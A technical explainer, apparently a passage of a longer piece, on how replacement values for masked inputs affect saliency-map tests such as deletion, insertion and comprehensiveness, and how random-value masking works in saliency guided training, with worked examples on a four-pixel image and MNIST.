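# Choosing replacement values for masked inputs when testing and training with saliency maps

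## Why a masked input needs a value, and what the value can change

A saliency map, or attribution, scores how much each feature of an input mattered to a model's prediction. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the readings at single time points in a series. Researchers use these maps to find out what a neural network relied on, for instance whether a classifier labelled a photograph "cow" because of the animal or because of the grass behind it. Feature scores are the most common type of explanation in machine learning, according to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that each introduced an explanation method. One in three of those papers evaluated its explanations only by showing examples, which is weak evidence because a map can look sensible to a person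 and still be wrong about the model.

Numerical tests evaluate a saliency map by experiment instead of by eye. The experimenter hides the features with high scores in the map by putting other values in their place, then records how far the model's output falls. The result depends on the replacement value, which papers also call a baseline, an imputation, a fill value or a reference.

### From a gradient to a map

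Take a grey image of only four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The top left pixel is 0.9, the top right 0.1, the bottom left 0.8 and the bottom right 0.5. Suppose that a model computes its score for some class as

score = 4 × (top left) − 3 × (top right) + 1 × (bottom left) + 0 × (bottom right)

The score for this image is 4.1. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel: 4, −3, 1 and 0. The saliency map is the absolute values of these rates, so the top left pixel has the highest saliency and the bottom right pixel has a saliency of 0.

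Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the same linear case. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear formula approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that formula are the gradient at that image. One backward pass computes all of these weights. A colour pixel has one weight each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines a saliency map by this gradient, and adds that raw gradient maps tend to be noisy.

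Text needs one more step because each word enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding, so the gradient has many entries per word. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, add these entries up to get one score for each word. In a classifier of film reviews, one would expect "wonderful" to score highest in the sentence "The plot was wonderful".

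### Why a network cannot go without an input

The score formula needs a value for every pixel, so we can't test the four-pixel map by removing the top left pixel and seeing how the score changes. Leaving out that pixel's term gives the same score as setting the pixel to 0, which is black. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) makes the general point that most models are functions of a complete list of features and have no defined output for part of the list. To test the effect of removing features, the experimenter has to use some rule to construct, from the model, a function whose output depends only on the features that remain.

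One such rule is to train a separate model for every subset of the features. Four pixels would need 16 models. An image of 28 by 28 pixels would need about 10 to the power of 236, so in practice experimenters keep the one trained model and fill the gaps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the filled input as

masked input = z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x′

where x is the original input, x′ holds the replacement values, z is a list with 1 for each feature to keep and 0 for each to hide, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Many text models do accept shorter inputs, so an experimenter can delete a word outright. The shortened sentence is still a new input, and often an odd one.

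### Four measures and their formulas

The deletion test replaces features from the most to the least important and records how fast the model's score, or its accuracy over many inputs, falls. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the procedure for colour images, extending an earlier one for binary pixels. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the test its name and added the insertion test, which starts from a fully replaced input and restores features, most important first.

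Write f(x) for the model's output for the predicted class, x(k) for the input after the top k features have given way to replacement values, and u(k) for the fully replaced input after the top k features have come back. With L steps, the two scores, in the form that Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, give them, are averages along a curve:

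deletion = (1/L) × [f(x(1)) + f(x(2)) + … + f(x(L))]

insertion = (1/L) × [f(u(1)) + f(u(2)) + … + f(u(L))]

Each average stands for the area under its curve. A good map should give a low deletion score, since the output ought to collapse early, and a high insertion score. Samek and colleagues measured the area over the deletion curve, so that higher is better:

area over the curve = (1/(L+1)) × the sum, for k = 0 to L, of [f(x) − f(x(k))]

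They then averaged this over all images. For a given model and image, the area over the curve is f(x) minus the curve's mean height, so it carries the same information as the area under the curve. The insertion and deletion tests are also related, because restoring the top k features gives the same input as replacing all the others. When the steps cover every feature, insertion amounts to deletion in reverse order.

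The four-pixel image shows how the replacement value affects a deletion curve. The map ranks the pixels top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, and the table lists the model's score as they are replaced in that order.

| Pixels replaced so far | Black (0) | Mid-grey (0.5) | White (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Top left | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Top left and top right | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
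| All but bottom right | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All four | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Deletion score | 0.33 | 1.45 | 2.58 |

The model, the image and the map are the same in every column. With black, the map looks excellent because replacing its top-ranked pixel, the top left one, removes nearly the whole score. With white, replacing that pixel raises the score, and the large fall comes only when the top right pixel is replaced. In a linear model, replacing a pixel changes the score by the pixel's weight times the difference between its new and old values. The top left pixel is already nearly white, so painting it white tests almost nothing.

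For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, proposed two measures that compare single inputs. Let r be the words that the map selects as important:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the important words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, and lower is better. Suppose a classifier gives "The plot was wonderful" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, "The plot was" 0.55, and "wonderful" alone 0.93. The one-word explanation "wonderful" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.02. Either measure can be negative, which means that the probability rose when words were removed. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words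 in turn and combine the results into an area over the curve, to avoid picking one cut-off for "important".

### Masking in a test and masking in training

All these measures apply to a trained model, but Ismail and colleagues use masks during training. Their method, saliency guided training, masks the features with the lowest gradients, which it treats as the least important, and penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the masked and unmasked inputs. Deletion and comprehensiveness instead mask the most important features, which is expected to change the output.

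A replacement value has to meet different requirements in testing and training. In a deletion test, it has to destroy evidence, and a value that leaves traces of the original makes a good map look poor. In training, the masked places should already hold little evidence, so the main concern is what the model learns from seeing the replacement thousands of times. A good reason for choosing a value in one setting may therefore not apply in the other. Ismail and colleagues train their image models with random values, but test on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black, by painting pixels black.

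Insertion and sufficiency tests keep the important features and hide the rest. The hidden part can be nearly the whole input, so the replacement value can make up most of what the model receives.

### The common replacement values

| Replacement | What stands in the masked place | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The number 0 in every channel | Means black in some datasets and average colour in others |
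| Mean | The average value of the dataset or the image | Barely changes a pixel that was near the average |
| Blur | A weighted average of the neighbouring pixels | Large, smooth shapes survive it |
| Noise | Random values from a fixed distribution | Adds fine detail that real images lack |
| Range resampling | A random draw between the lowest and highest value of the feature's channel | Neighbouring values need not fit together |
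| Background replacement | The dataset's known empty value, such as black in MNIST | Few datasets have one |
| Special token | A placeholder that stands for a missing word | The model may not have learned to treat it as empty |
| Previous-word substitution | The nearest high-salience word before the masked one | Produces repetitions that ordinary text seldom contains |
| Removal | Nothing, and the remaining words close up | Shortens the sentence and can break its grammar |
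| Generated content | A plausible filling from a generative model | The filling may bring the evidence back |

The names in the left-hand column are imprecise. Image pipelines usually rescale their data so that each channel has mean zero, and Gevaert and colleagues point out that "zero" is then the same as "mean". If a paper reports zeros without reporting the rescaling, readers can't tell which colour was used.

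Blur is a special case for another reason. Covert and colleagues include it among the ways of removing features, but only as an approximate one, since the blurred patch still depends on the pixels it covers, and something as large as a mountain survives the blurring. Their own preference, on grounds of probability theory, is to use no single value. The model's output should be an average over everything the hidden features might have been, given the visible ones:

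F(visible part) = E[ f(X) | visible part ]

This is hard to compute for images. Generated content can serve as an approximation to it, as good as the generator is.

Some maps need a replacement value before any test begins. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the real one. Sarpong and Commey apply it to a model that multiplies two features, with the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), each feature gets a credit of one half. With the reference (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit. Both answers are valid, because each explains the difference from its own reference. Testing such a map therefore requires choosing two values, one for computing the map and one for replacing the masked inputs.

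### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar input

In the four-pixel example, the replacement value mattered only through its distance from the original, because a linear formula behaves the same way everywhere. A trained network can behave differently on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those it was trained on, because it did not learn its outputs for them from data. A photograph partly covered by grey squares is usually such an input. If the probability of "dog" drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when grey squares cover the dog's face, the face may have been the evidence. But grey squares may also lower the probability wherever they are placed, in which case covering the lawn would have had the same effect.

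Ismail and colleagues note that when the replacement comes from a different distribution, performance may fall because of the shift or because of the lost information, and the test does not separate the two. The objection predates their paper, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) traces it to two 2017 papers, one by Dabkowski and Gal and the other by Fong and Vedaldi. One response is to retrain the model on masked data, as *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed, but the result then describes a new model.

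*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared replacement values by how far they lowered the model's class scores, and found that those which removed information more efficiently also pushed images out of distribution faster. Some experimenters limit this shift by stopping the masking early. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels, 15.7 per cent of each image, and Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15 per cent.

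Stopping early does not help with insertion, because its first input is entirely artificial. According to *Back to the Baseline*, maps then score well if they return the model to familiar kinds of input in a few steps, whether or not they rank the evidence correctly. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a related reason: deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black image far from it. That paper's own method also does best on deletion, but this difference in starting points holds regardless.

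Masking can also add evidence that was not in the original input. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of a photograph on a plain canvas, which a classifier may label "balloon" because of its outline. For their insertion score, they therefore add pixels to a blurred image, which has no such sharp edges. For their deletion score, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

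A partial check is to run the same test with the features in random order, since random masks also produce unusual inputs. DeYoung and colleagues did this for every dataset in their main comparison. On film reviews, removing words at random gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, against 0.142 for words chosen by gradient. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, words chosen by the network's attention weights scored 0.037 and random words 0.034, so almost all of that fall in the model's output would have happened without a saliency map. The comparison is rough because important words may be close together while random ones are scattered, and these two patterns of gaps may not make the input equally unusual.

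## Training image models with random values from each channel's range

Ordinary training teaches a classifier to give the right label but doesn't constrain its gradients. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore have very different saliency maps, and one may give high scores to scattered background pixels. Ismail and colleagues designed saliency guided training to reduce this noise by changing the network itself, so that its plain gradient gives a cleaner map.

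### One training step

For each batch of training images, the procedure has five steps:

1. Pass the images X through the network f and compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature.
2. Sort the features of each image by gradient, lowest first.
3. Put new values in place of the bottom k features, which gives a masked copy X̃.
4. Pass X̃ through the same network.
5. Compute a loss from both outputs and update the network's weights.

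The gradients change as the network learns, so an image gets a new mask each time it comes up. The loss is

loss = L(f(X), y) + λ × D( f(X) ‖ f(X̃) )

where L is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one list of class probabilities, q, departs from another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = the sum over all classes of p × log(p/q)

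The KL term is 0 when the two lists of probabilities are equal. Suppose a network with two classes gives the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for an image and 0.6 and 0.4 for its masked copy, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.105 and the KL term is 0.226. The number λ weights consistency relative to accuracy. Ismail and colleagues use λ = 1 throughout, so the loss here is about 0.33.

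Step 2 is ambiguous because gradients can be negative. In the four-pixel image, the gradients were 4 (top left), −3 (top right), 1 (bottom left) and 0 (bottom right). With k = 2, sorting by absolute value masks the two bottom pixels. Sorting by signed value masks the top right and bottom right pixels, although the top right one has the second-largest influence on the score. Ismail and colleagues write of low or small gradients without specifying which order they mean. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, deliberately sort by signed value. They reason that a strongly negative gradient marks a region whose removal would raise the class score, such as another object in the background, and that masking it lets the model focus on the foreground. But this trains the network to ignore evidence against a class, which is a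 different aim from removing noise.

### Why the gradients of irrelevant inputs should shrink

A linear score shows the mechanism. Let the masked pixels have weights w, original values x and replacement values r. Masking then changes the score by the sum of w × (r − x). For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in score, so the square can stand in for it here. If every r is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, the average penalty is

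average penalty = [sum of w × (0.5 − x)]² + (1/12) × [sum of w²]

A constant mid-grey replacement would give only the first term. The second term comes from the randomness, and 1/12 is the variance of a uniform draw. Suppose two masked pixels are equally bright and have weights of 3 and −3. With a constant grey, their effects cancel and the penalty is 0, so training leaves both weights unchanged. With random draws, the average penalty is 1.5, and it reaches 0 only if both weights are 0.

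The same calculation explains why black would be a poor replacement value for training on MNIST. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. That is an advantage in a deletion test, but in training it makes the penalty 0 whatever the weight, so the penalty doesn't train the network to ignore the background.

Random values have another advantage in a deep network, where the gradient differs from point to point. Training with one fixed replacement only requires the network's output to be the same at the original value and the replacement, so the output may still vary between them. Random values drawn during training are spread across the range. If the output stays the same for all of them, the gradient in that direction is 0.

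This argument can fail because a gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradients of its class probabilities are small everywhere, even on the object, so the bottom half can include pixels that matter. The KL term would then push the network to stop using them. The method also does not correct a network that relies on misleading features, because those with high gradients are not masked.

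### Range resampling

For images, Ismail and colleagues replace each low-gradient feature with "a random variable within the color channel input range". In their example, they mask the pixel at position 2 × 3 of an RGB image by replacing its red, green and blue values, each with a random value from that channel's range. The resulting colour may occur nowhere else in the picture.

Range resampling has a practical advantage over filling with zeros. If a pipeline rescales the pixel values, each channel's minimum and maximum change too, so values drawn uniformly between them can still be anything from the darkest to the brightest shade.

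The description gives the limits of the random draw but not its distribution, though uniform is the natural reading. It also does not specify whether the range is that of the single image, the batch or the whole dataset. In a photograph taken at night, for example, blue values might run from 0 to 0.4. Uniform draws from that range would average 0.2, while uniform draws from a dataset range of 0 to 1 would average 0.5 and stand out as bright specks.

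Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi give the MNIST training command for *Saliency Guided Training* on GitHub. It sets the share of features to mask at 0.5 and has a separate switch called RandomMasking. In their instructions, they don't define the range of the random values or explain what fills the masked places when the switch is off. A run without the switch may therefore use another replacement value, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the training script before relying on the default.

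### The arithmetic on MNIST

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and k = 50 per cent masks 392 of them. Suppose all 392 are black, which is possible because about four pixels in five are black in a typical digit. Uniform draws between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so masking raises the mean brightness of the whole image by

(392/784) × 0.5 = 0.25

The average MNIST image has a mean brightness of about 0.13, so its masked copy is almost three times as bright. The copy is also speckled, because two neighbouring masked pixels differ by a third of the full range on average. About 39 of the 392 masked pixels are brighter than 0.9, which is as bright as the strokes of the digit.

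Other kinds of noise would have different effects on the same 392 black pixels:

| Replacement | Average rise in mean brightness | What the masked places look like |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw between 0 and 1 | 0.25 | Every shade of grey is equally common |
| Draw from the dataset's own pixel values | About 0.065 | About four in five stay black, and most of the others are grey or white |
| Gaussian noise with the image's mean and spread | About 0.065 | About a third of the values are darker than black |
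| Gaussian noise added to the original pixel | 0 | Values scatter around black |

When replacement values are drawn from the data, common shades still appear more often than rare ones. The draw ignores neighbouring pixels, however, so white dots appear where no stroke passes. Adding noise to a pixel differs from replacing it because the original value remains in the sum, and if the noise is weak, the evidence remains too.

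Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, use the matched Gaussian noise in the third row because blocking out regions shifts the inputs away from the data. They describe adding noise to the masked regions, but their formula replaces the pixels with noise.

Unlike a uniform draw on MNIST, matched noise preserves the overall brightness when the masked pixels are typical of the image, but some of its values lie outside the possible range. The method is related to saliency guided training, but it chooses the pixels with a second network, trained jointly with the classifier, instead of with gradients. The classifier learns from masked and unmasked images, and a penalty keeps its internal representations of the two close.

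A half-masked digit full of random speckle is unlike any real MNIST image. This matters less in training than in testing, because the network learns what to output for such images. However, a later deletion test that also filled pixels with random values would not compare this network fairly with an ordinarily trained one, because only the first was trained on speckled images. Ismail and colleagues avoid this problem on MNIST by replacing pixels with black in the test.

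### Accuracy

The supplement by Ismail and colleagues uses k = 50 per cent for all three of its image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and BIRD (260 bird species). *SMOOT* (Karkehabadi, Homayoun and Sasan, 2023) and *SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) later reran saliency guided training to compare it with their own variants.

| Source | Dataset and network | Ordinary training (% correct) | Saliency guided (% correct) |
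|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues | MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Ismail and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Ismail and colleagues | BIRD, VGG16 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues, *SMOOT* | Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 93.60 | 93.35 |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues, *SMOOT* | CIFAR-10, small transformer | 95.65 | 96.05 |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues, *SMOOT* | CIFAR-100, small transformer | 75.75 | 78.10 |
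| Karkehabadi and colleagues, *SaliencyDecor* | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.59 | 92.77 |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues, *SaliencyDecor* | Tiny ImageNet, small transformer | 72.4 | 72.9 |

The original differences in accuracy are small. They amount to 10 more errors on MNIST and 50 more on CIFAR-10, each with 10,000 test images. The gain on BIRD is about 4 images out of 1,350, too few to count as an improvement. Ismail and colleagues don't report how much these accuracies vary across training runs.

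In the 2026 rerun, saliency guided training lowered the accuracy of the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.5, starting from a stronger baseline. Accuracy rose for transformers, by more than two points on CIFAR-100, possibly because masking with noise gives the network more varied training images, a common way to improve accuracy. The method may therefore raise or lower accuracy on a new dataset.

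### Memory, time and fine-tuning

Saliency guided training needs about twice the memory of ordinary training, according to Ismail and colleagues, because it keeps an original and a masked version of each batch. It also takes longer. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took about 47 minutes (118 epochs, or passes through the training data, of about 24 seconds each), while saliency guided training took about 2 hours and 35 minutes (124 epochs of about 75 seconds each). Almost all of the difference comes from the longer epochs, since each step needs an extra backward pass to rank the pixels and an extra forward pass for the masked copy.

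Ismail and colleagues also tried training a network normally and then fine-tuning it with the saliency guided loss. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuning took 70 epochs, or about 1 hour and 28 minutes if these epochs also last 75 seconds. Compared with using the saliency guided loss from the start, this saves about an hour for someone who already has a trained network, but only about 20 minutes for someone who has to train one first. On MNIST, fine-tuning saved little training time, and the fine-tuned network's deletion score fell between those of the normally trained network and the one trained with the saliency guided loss from the start.

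### How much to mask

Ismail and colleagues set k to 50 per cent for all three image datasets in the original paper, but half the pixels is too many to mask if the object fills most of the frame. For their synthetic time series, they chose values from 2 to 90 per cent, depending on the dataset and the network.

SMOOT sets k separately for each image. It starts at 50 per cent and moves between 20 and 80 per cent, depending on how the class probabilities change when the pixels are masked. On MNIST the number of masked pixels ranged from 234 to 544, with a median of 388, so the typical image stayed close to the original setting. Karkehabadi and colleagues motivate SMOOT with a CIFAR-10 experiment in which masking the pixels with the highest gradients at first raised accuracy for 16 per cent of the test images. This result is a reason for caution about treating gradients as a measure of importance,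 but it is weaker support for adapting k, because k counts the pixels with the lowest gradients. The replacement rule in SMOOT is also worded differently, with random values drawn from the range of the remaining pixels. This range is narrower whenever the masked pixels include the darkest or brightest point of the image.

SaliencyDecor adds a penalty on correlations between a network's internal features, on the theory that correlated features spread the gradient over redundant inputs. It ranks the input by absolute gradient and masks 25 per cent of it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.12 per cent with a quarter of the input masked, 94.75 with half masked and 94.96 with three quarters masked, so within this method the amount of masking made little difference to accuracy. Karkehabadi and colleagues say the masking step replaces the least important features but don't name the replacement value, so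 a reader can't reproduce the masked images from their description.

### Combinations with adversarial training

Two other variants add adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to raise its error. Li and colleagues applied the combination to detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They replaced the 10 per cent of features with the lowest saliency with random values from the feature range, then added the adversarial change to the masked image. They chose a small percentage because X-rays have little background.

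They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over test images from the training source and from outside sources, ordinary training scored 0.78, saliency guided training 0.79, and saliency guided training combined with adversarial training 0.81. When they varied k from 0 to 20 per cent, the average stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 with no steady trend, so masking added little to adversarial training. Their heat maps also showed that saliency guided training alone did not stop the network from using misleading cues, such as the tags on the borders of some X-rays.

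In *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024) reverse the order by creating the adversarial image first and then masking its low-gradient features with random values. They also swap the two arguments of the KL divergence, which changes the penalty from 0.23 to 0.31 in the two-class example above.

They found that saliency guided training alone made networks more robust to attack. On MNIST, under an attack that shifts every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that raises the loss, an ordinary network classified 27.88 per cent of the digits correctly. Saliency guided networks classified 51.79 per cent correctly when 30 per cent of the features were masked in training, and 44.29 per cent when half were masked. Guesmi and colleagues note that an earlier study had reached the opposite conclusion about robustness. Their comparison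 doesn't show what caused the gain, because they did not train a network with randomly chosen pixels masked. Exposure to noisy images might make a network more robust whichever pixels the noise covers.

*Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) uses saliency guided training, with the same low-gradient mask and KL penalty, to make a model for small devices focus on the features that matter for diagnosis.

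### Whether random values are the better choice

None of these papers isolates the effect of random values on an image model. That would require training the same network several times with the same k and λ, changing only whether the masked pixels are replaced with uniform draws, black, the channel mean or blur. Ismail and colleagues compared replacements for text, where repeating the previous high-salience word did best, but for images they report only range resampling. Li and colleagues varied k and λ, and Guesmi and colleagues varied k. SMOOT and SaliencyDecor also focus on how much to mask. The improvements reported in these papers come from the whole procedure, so it is unclear how much the random values contribute.

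The nearest evidence comes from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), which trains a network to produce masks that remove the evidence for a class, rather than training a classifier. The weights of the pre-trained image encoder stay fixed. Half the time, a strongly blurred copy of the image fills the masked area, and otherwise a random colour with Gaussian noise fills it. According to the paper, this mixture greatly improved the masks because the network could no longer make strong assumptions about how the final image would look. A classifier trained with a single constant replacement might likewise learn to recognise masked areas by their colour. The linear calculation gives a separate reason to prefer random values, because they penalise each irrelevant weight, whereas a constant replacement can let weights cancel out.

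## Testing with background pixels when the empty value is known

On MNIST, black comes close to a replacement value that carries no evidence, because a black pixel is where the pen did not go. Ismail and colleagues used this when they tested their networks. They painted a growing share of the highest-ranked pixels black and recorded how the accuracy fell.

### The MNIST results

Ismail and colleagues report the area under the accuracy curve for plain gradient maps, without units. A smaller area is better. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that accuracy and the share of masked pixels both run from 0 to 100 per cent, because measuring masking as a count of the 784 pixels would put the mean accuracy either below chance or above 100 per cent.

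| Training | Area under the curve | Implied mean accuracy along the curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3360.4 | 33.6 |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuned with the saliency guided loss | 2258.8 | 22.6 |
| Saliency guided from the start | 1817.6 | 18.2 |

The area can't fall to 0, because once every pixel is black, the network gives all images the same label and is still right about one time in ten. The lowest plausible area is therefore near 1,000. Saliency guided training removed about two thirds of the ordinary network's area above that minimum, and fine-tuning removed a little under half.

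Ismail and colleagues repeated the experiment five times and also plotted curves for other gradient-based maps, such as integrated gradients. Saliency guided training gave the steeper fall in accuracy with each map. The graphs include a random-order control, but the table of areas does not. This omission matters because the table compares different networks as well as different maps. A network can lose accuracy quickly because its map is right, or because missing strokes in general reduce its accuracy sharply. The random-order area for each network would help distinguish these two causes.

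### Black, the mean and retraining

Ismail and colleagues also tested how much the choice of black matters. For an ordinarily trained network, they plotted three accuracy curves: one with the top-ranked pixels painted black, one with those pixels set to the mean value, and one with the network retrained after the removal. They argue that only the black curve is trustworthy, because uninformative pixels in MNIST are black. The mean is a dark grey, and patches of it don't resemble anything in the training set, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from their unfamiliarity. The retrained curve measures the accuracy of new networks, not the original one.

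The objections to the mean and to retraining are sound, but they do not prove that the black curve is right. MNIST has no list of the pixels a network uses, so there is no correct curve to compare the three with. The comparison also covers only the ordinary network, so it does not show whether saliency guided training would keep its lead if the experimenter used the mean instead of black.

### Familiar pixels in an unfamiliar digit

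Replacing pixels with black causes a smaller distribution shift than replacing them with grey, but doesn't eliminate it. A network responds to combinations of pixels, and an image can be unusual as a whole even if black is common at every position. For example, people don't write a 7 with a dozen small holes in its stem, even though every pixel in such an image has an ordinary value.

Erasing the right strokes from a digit can leave a normal-looking image of a different digit, as when an 8 becomes a 3 or a 6. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) did this deliberately in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to test DeepLIFT, their method for scoring each input by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. They subtracted each pixel's score for a target class from its score for the true class, then erased up to 157 pixels,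 a fifth of the image, in order of that difference. They measured success over 1,000 test images by the change in the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities.

Erasing strokes can turn an 8 into a clear 3, and an accuracy curve cannot distinguish this from a real loss of evidence. If masking leaves the network 95 per cent sure of a 3, the network has read the altered picture correctly, and the fall in accuracy shows that the erased strokes separated an 8 from a 3. If masking instead leaves every digit at 10 per cent, the network has no evidence for any particular digit. Both cases count as one error. Recording all ten probabilities, which the network already computes, would distinguish them.

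### Gaps that count as evidence

The empty left side of a 3 helps identify the digit, because strokes there would make it an 8. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018), a paper on contrastive explanation, treats such absences as part of a complete explanation. It borrows the term "pertinent negative" from medicine, where the absence of sputum and chills can help doctors make a diagnosis. In the paper's MNIST examples, the explanation of a digit includes pixels that must stay empty.

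Background replacement cannot test a claim of this kind. Suppose a black pixel in the gap has a weight of −3 for the class "3" in a linear model. The gradient map correctly gives it a saliency of 3. Painting it white would lower the score by 3, but painting it black changes the score by −3 × (0 − 0) = 0. The deletion test therefore uses a step on this pixel without changing the score, which lowers the map's rating.

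Turning black pixels white would test the gap, but it would also add white specks where no stroke passes. It would also measure how the network responds when evidence for another digit appears, which is a different question. A map that marks both strokes and gaps needs both tests, and the results should be kept separate.

### How far finding the strokes goes

This limitation affects the comparison between the two training methods. Saliency guided training should shrink the gradients of background pixels, which moves stroke pixels up the ranking. Only stroke pixels can change the output in the black deletion test. A map with half its top-ranked pixels in the background therefore needs twice as many steps to erase the same number of stroke pixels, even if it describes its network accurately.

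A rough estimate, which is not in the paper, shows how large this effect could be. About 150 of the 784 pixels in a typical digit are not black. Imagine a "map" that ignores the network and simply ranks pixels by brightness. After 19 per cent of the steps, the image is entirely black. Even if the network made no additional errors until the last bit of stroke disappeared, the area would be

19 × 99.4 + 81 × 10 ≈ 2,700

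If accuracy instead fell evenly over those first steps, the area would be about 1,850. The ordinary network's gradient map scored 3,360, which is worse than a copy of the image would have scored. The saliency guided score of 1,818 is close to what a copy might get.

The saliency guided map may still be a better account of its network. If the training made the network indifferent to the background, a map concentrated on the strokes is correct. But the areas alone do not show that the map ranks the stroke pixels well against one another, which is the harder part of the task. It would help to add the area for the brightness ranking and a deletion curve that ranks and masks only the pixels that were not originally black.

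### A mask in training and another in the test

Ismail and colleagues write that a model should be trained with the mask used in testing, so that its training data includes similar masked inputs. Their MNIST experiment does not meet this condition. They trained the ordinary network only on unmasked images. They trained the saliency guided network on digits with half of the pixels set to random values, but tested it on digits with pixels set to black.

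Using random values in training and black in the test is easier to defend than the rule, since black would make the training penalty almost ineffective and random values would make the test unfair. Neither network has trained on images masked with black, though the saliency guided one has been trained to keep its output stable when an image changes. That training would, if anything, slow its loss of accuracy and raise the area under its accuracy curve, so its low area is unlikely to come from having trained with masks.

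### When zero is not black

Everything so far assumes that the test really paints pixels black. A common slip in the code prevents this. Many pipelines subtract the mean brightness of the dataset from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation. For the MNIST training images these numbers are 0.1307 and 0.3081, as a short program in *MNIST mean and std*, a thread on the DeepLearning.AI forum, shows. On the new scale,

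black = (0 − 0.1307) / 0.3081 = −0.42

white = (1 − 0.1307) / 0.3081 = 2.82

and the number 0 stands for an original brightness of 0.1307, a dark grey. An experimenter who writes zeros into the rescaled image has run the mean-value test and will report it as the black one.

If a test masks 392 black pixels, half the image, filling them with real black changes nothing. Filling them with zeros adds 392 × 0.1307 = 51 units of brightness, spread evenly across those pixels, which is half the total brightness of an average digit's strokes. Each filled pixel then changes the score by its weight times 0.1307, and because every pixel gets brighter, the effects on the score can add up across hundreds of pixels.

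| Rescaling | Black becomes | White becomes | The number 0 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | Black |
| Mean 0.1307, standard deviation 0.3081 | −0.42 | 2.82 | Dark grey |
| 0.5 for both numbers | −1 | 1 | Mid-grey |
| Subtract 1 | −1 | 0 | White |

One poster in the PyTorch forum thread *In the Examples, why they are using transforms.Normalize((0.1307,), (0.3081,)* quotes a tutorial that uses the setting with 0.5 for colour images.

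The last row comes from an experiment in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017). They built two networks for MNIST, one for pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other for pixels coded from −1 to 0. They adjusted the first-layer biases to cancel the shift, so the networks had the same weights, predictions and accuracy (98.3 per cent). Integrated gradients with a reference of zero still gave different maps for the two networks, because zero was black for one and white for the other. The maps were identical when the reference was the smallest pixel value in the dataset.

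The smallest value can also fail as a replacement. Kindermans and colleagues next added a fixed checkered pattern to every image, again with constants that cancelled it, and this time the maps with the black reference changed too, because the background no longer had a single value. Their result implies that it is more reliable to pass an all-black image through the same preprocessing as the real images and use the output, pixel by pixel, as the replacement. For the checkered images, this would have produced the checkered pattern and left the difference between image and reference unchanged.

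### Time series with a known noise distribution

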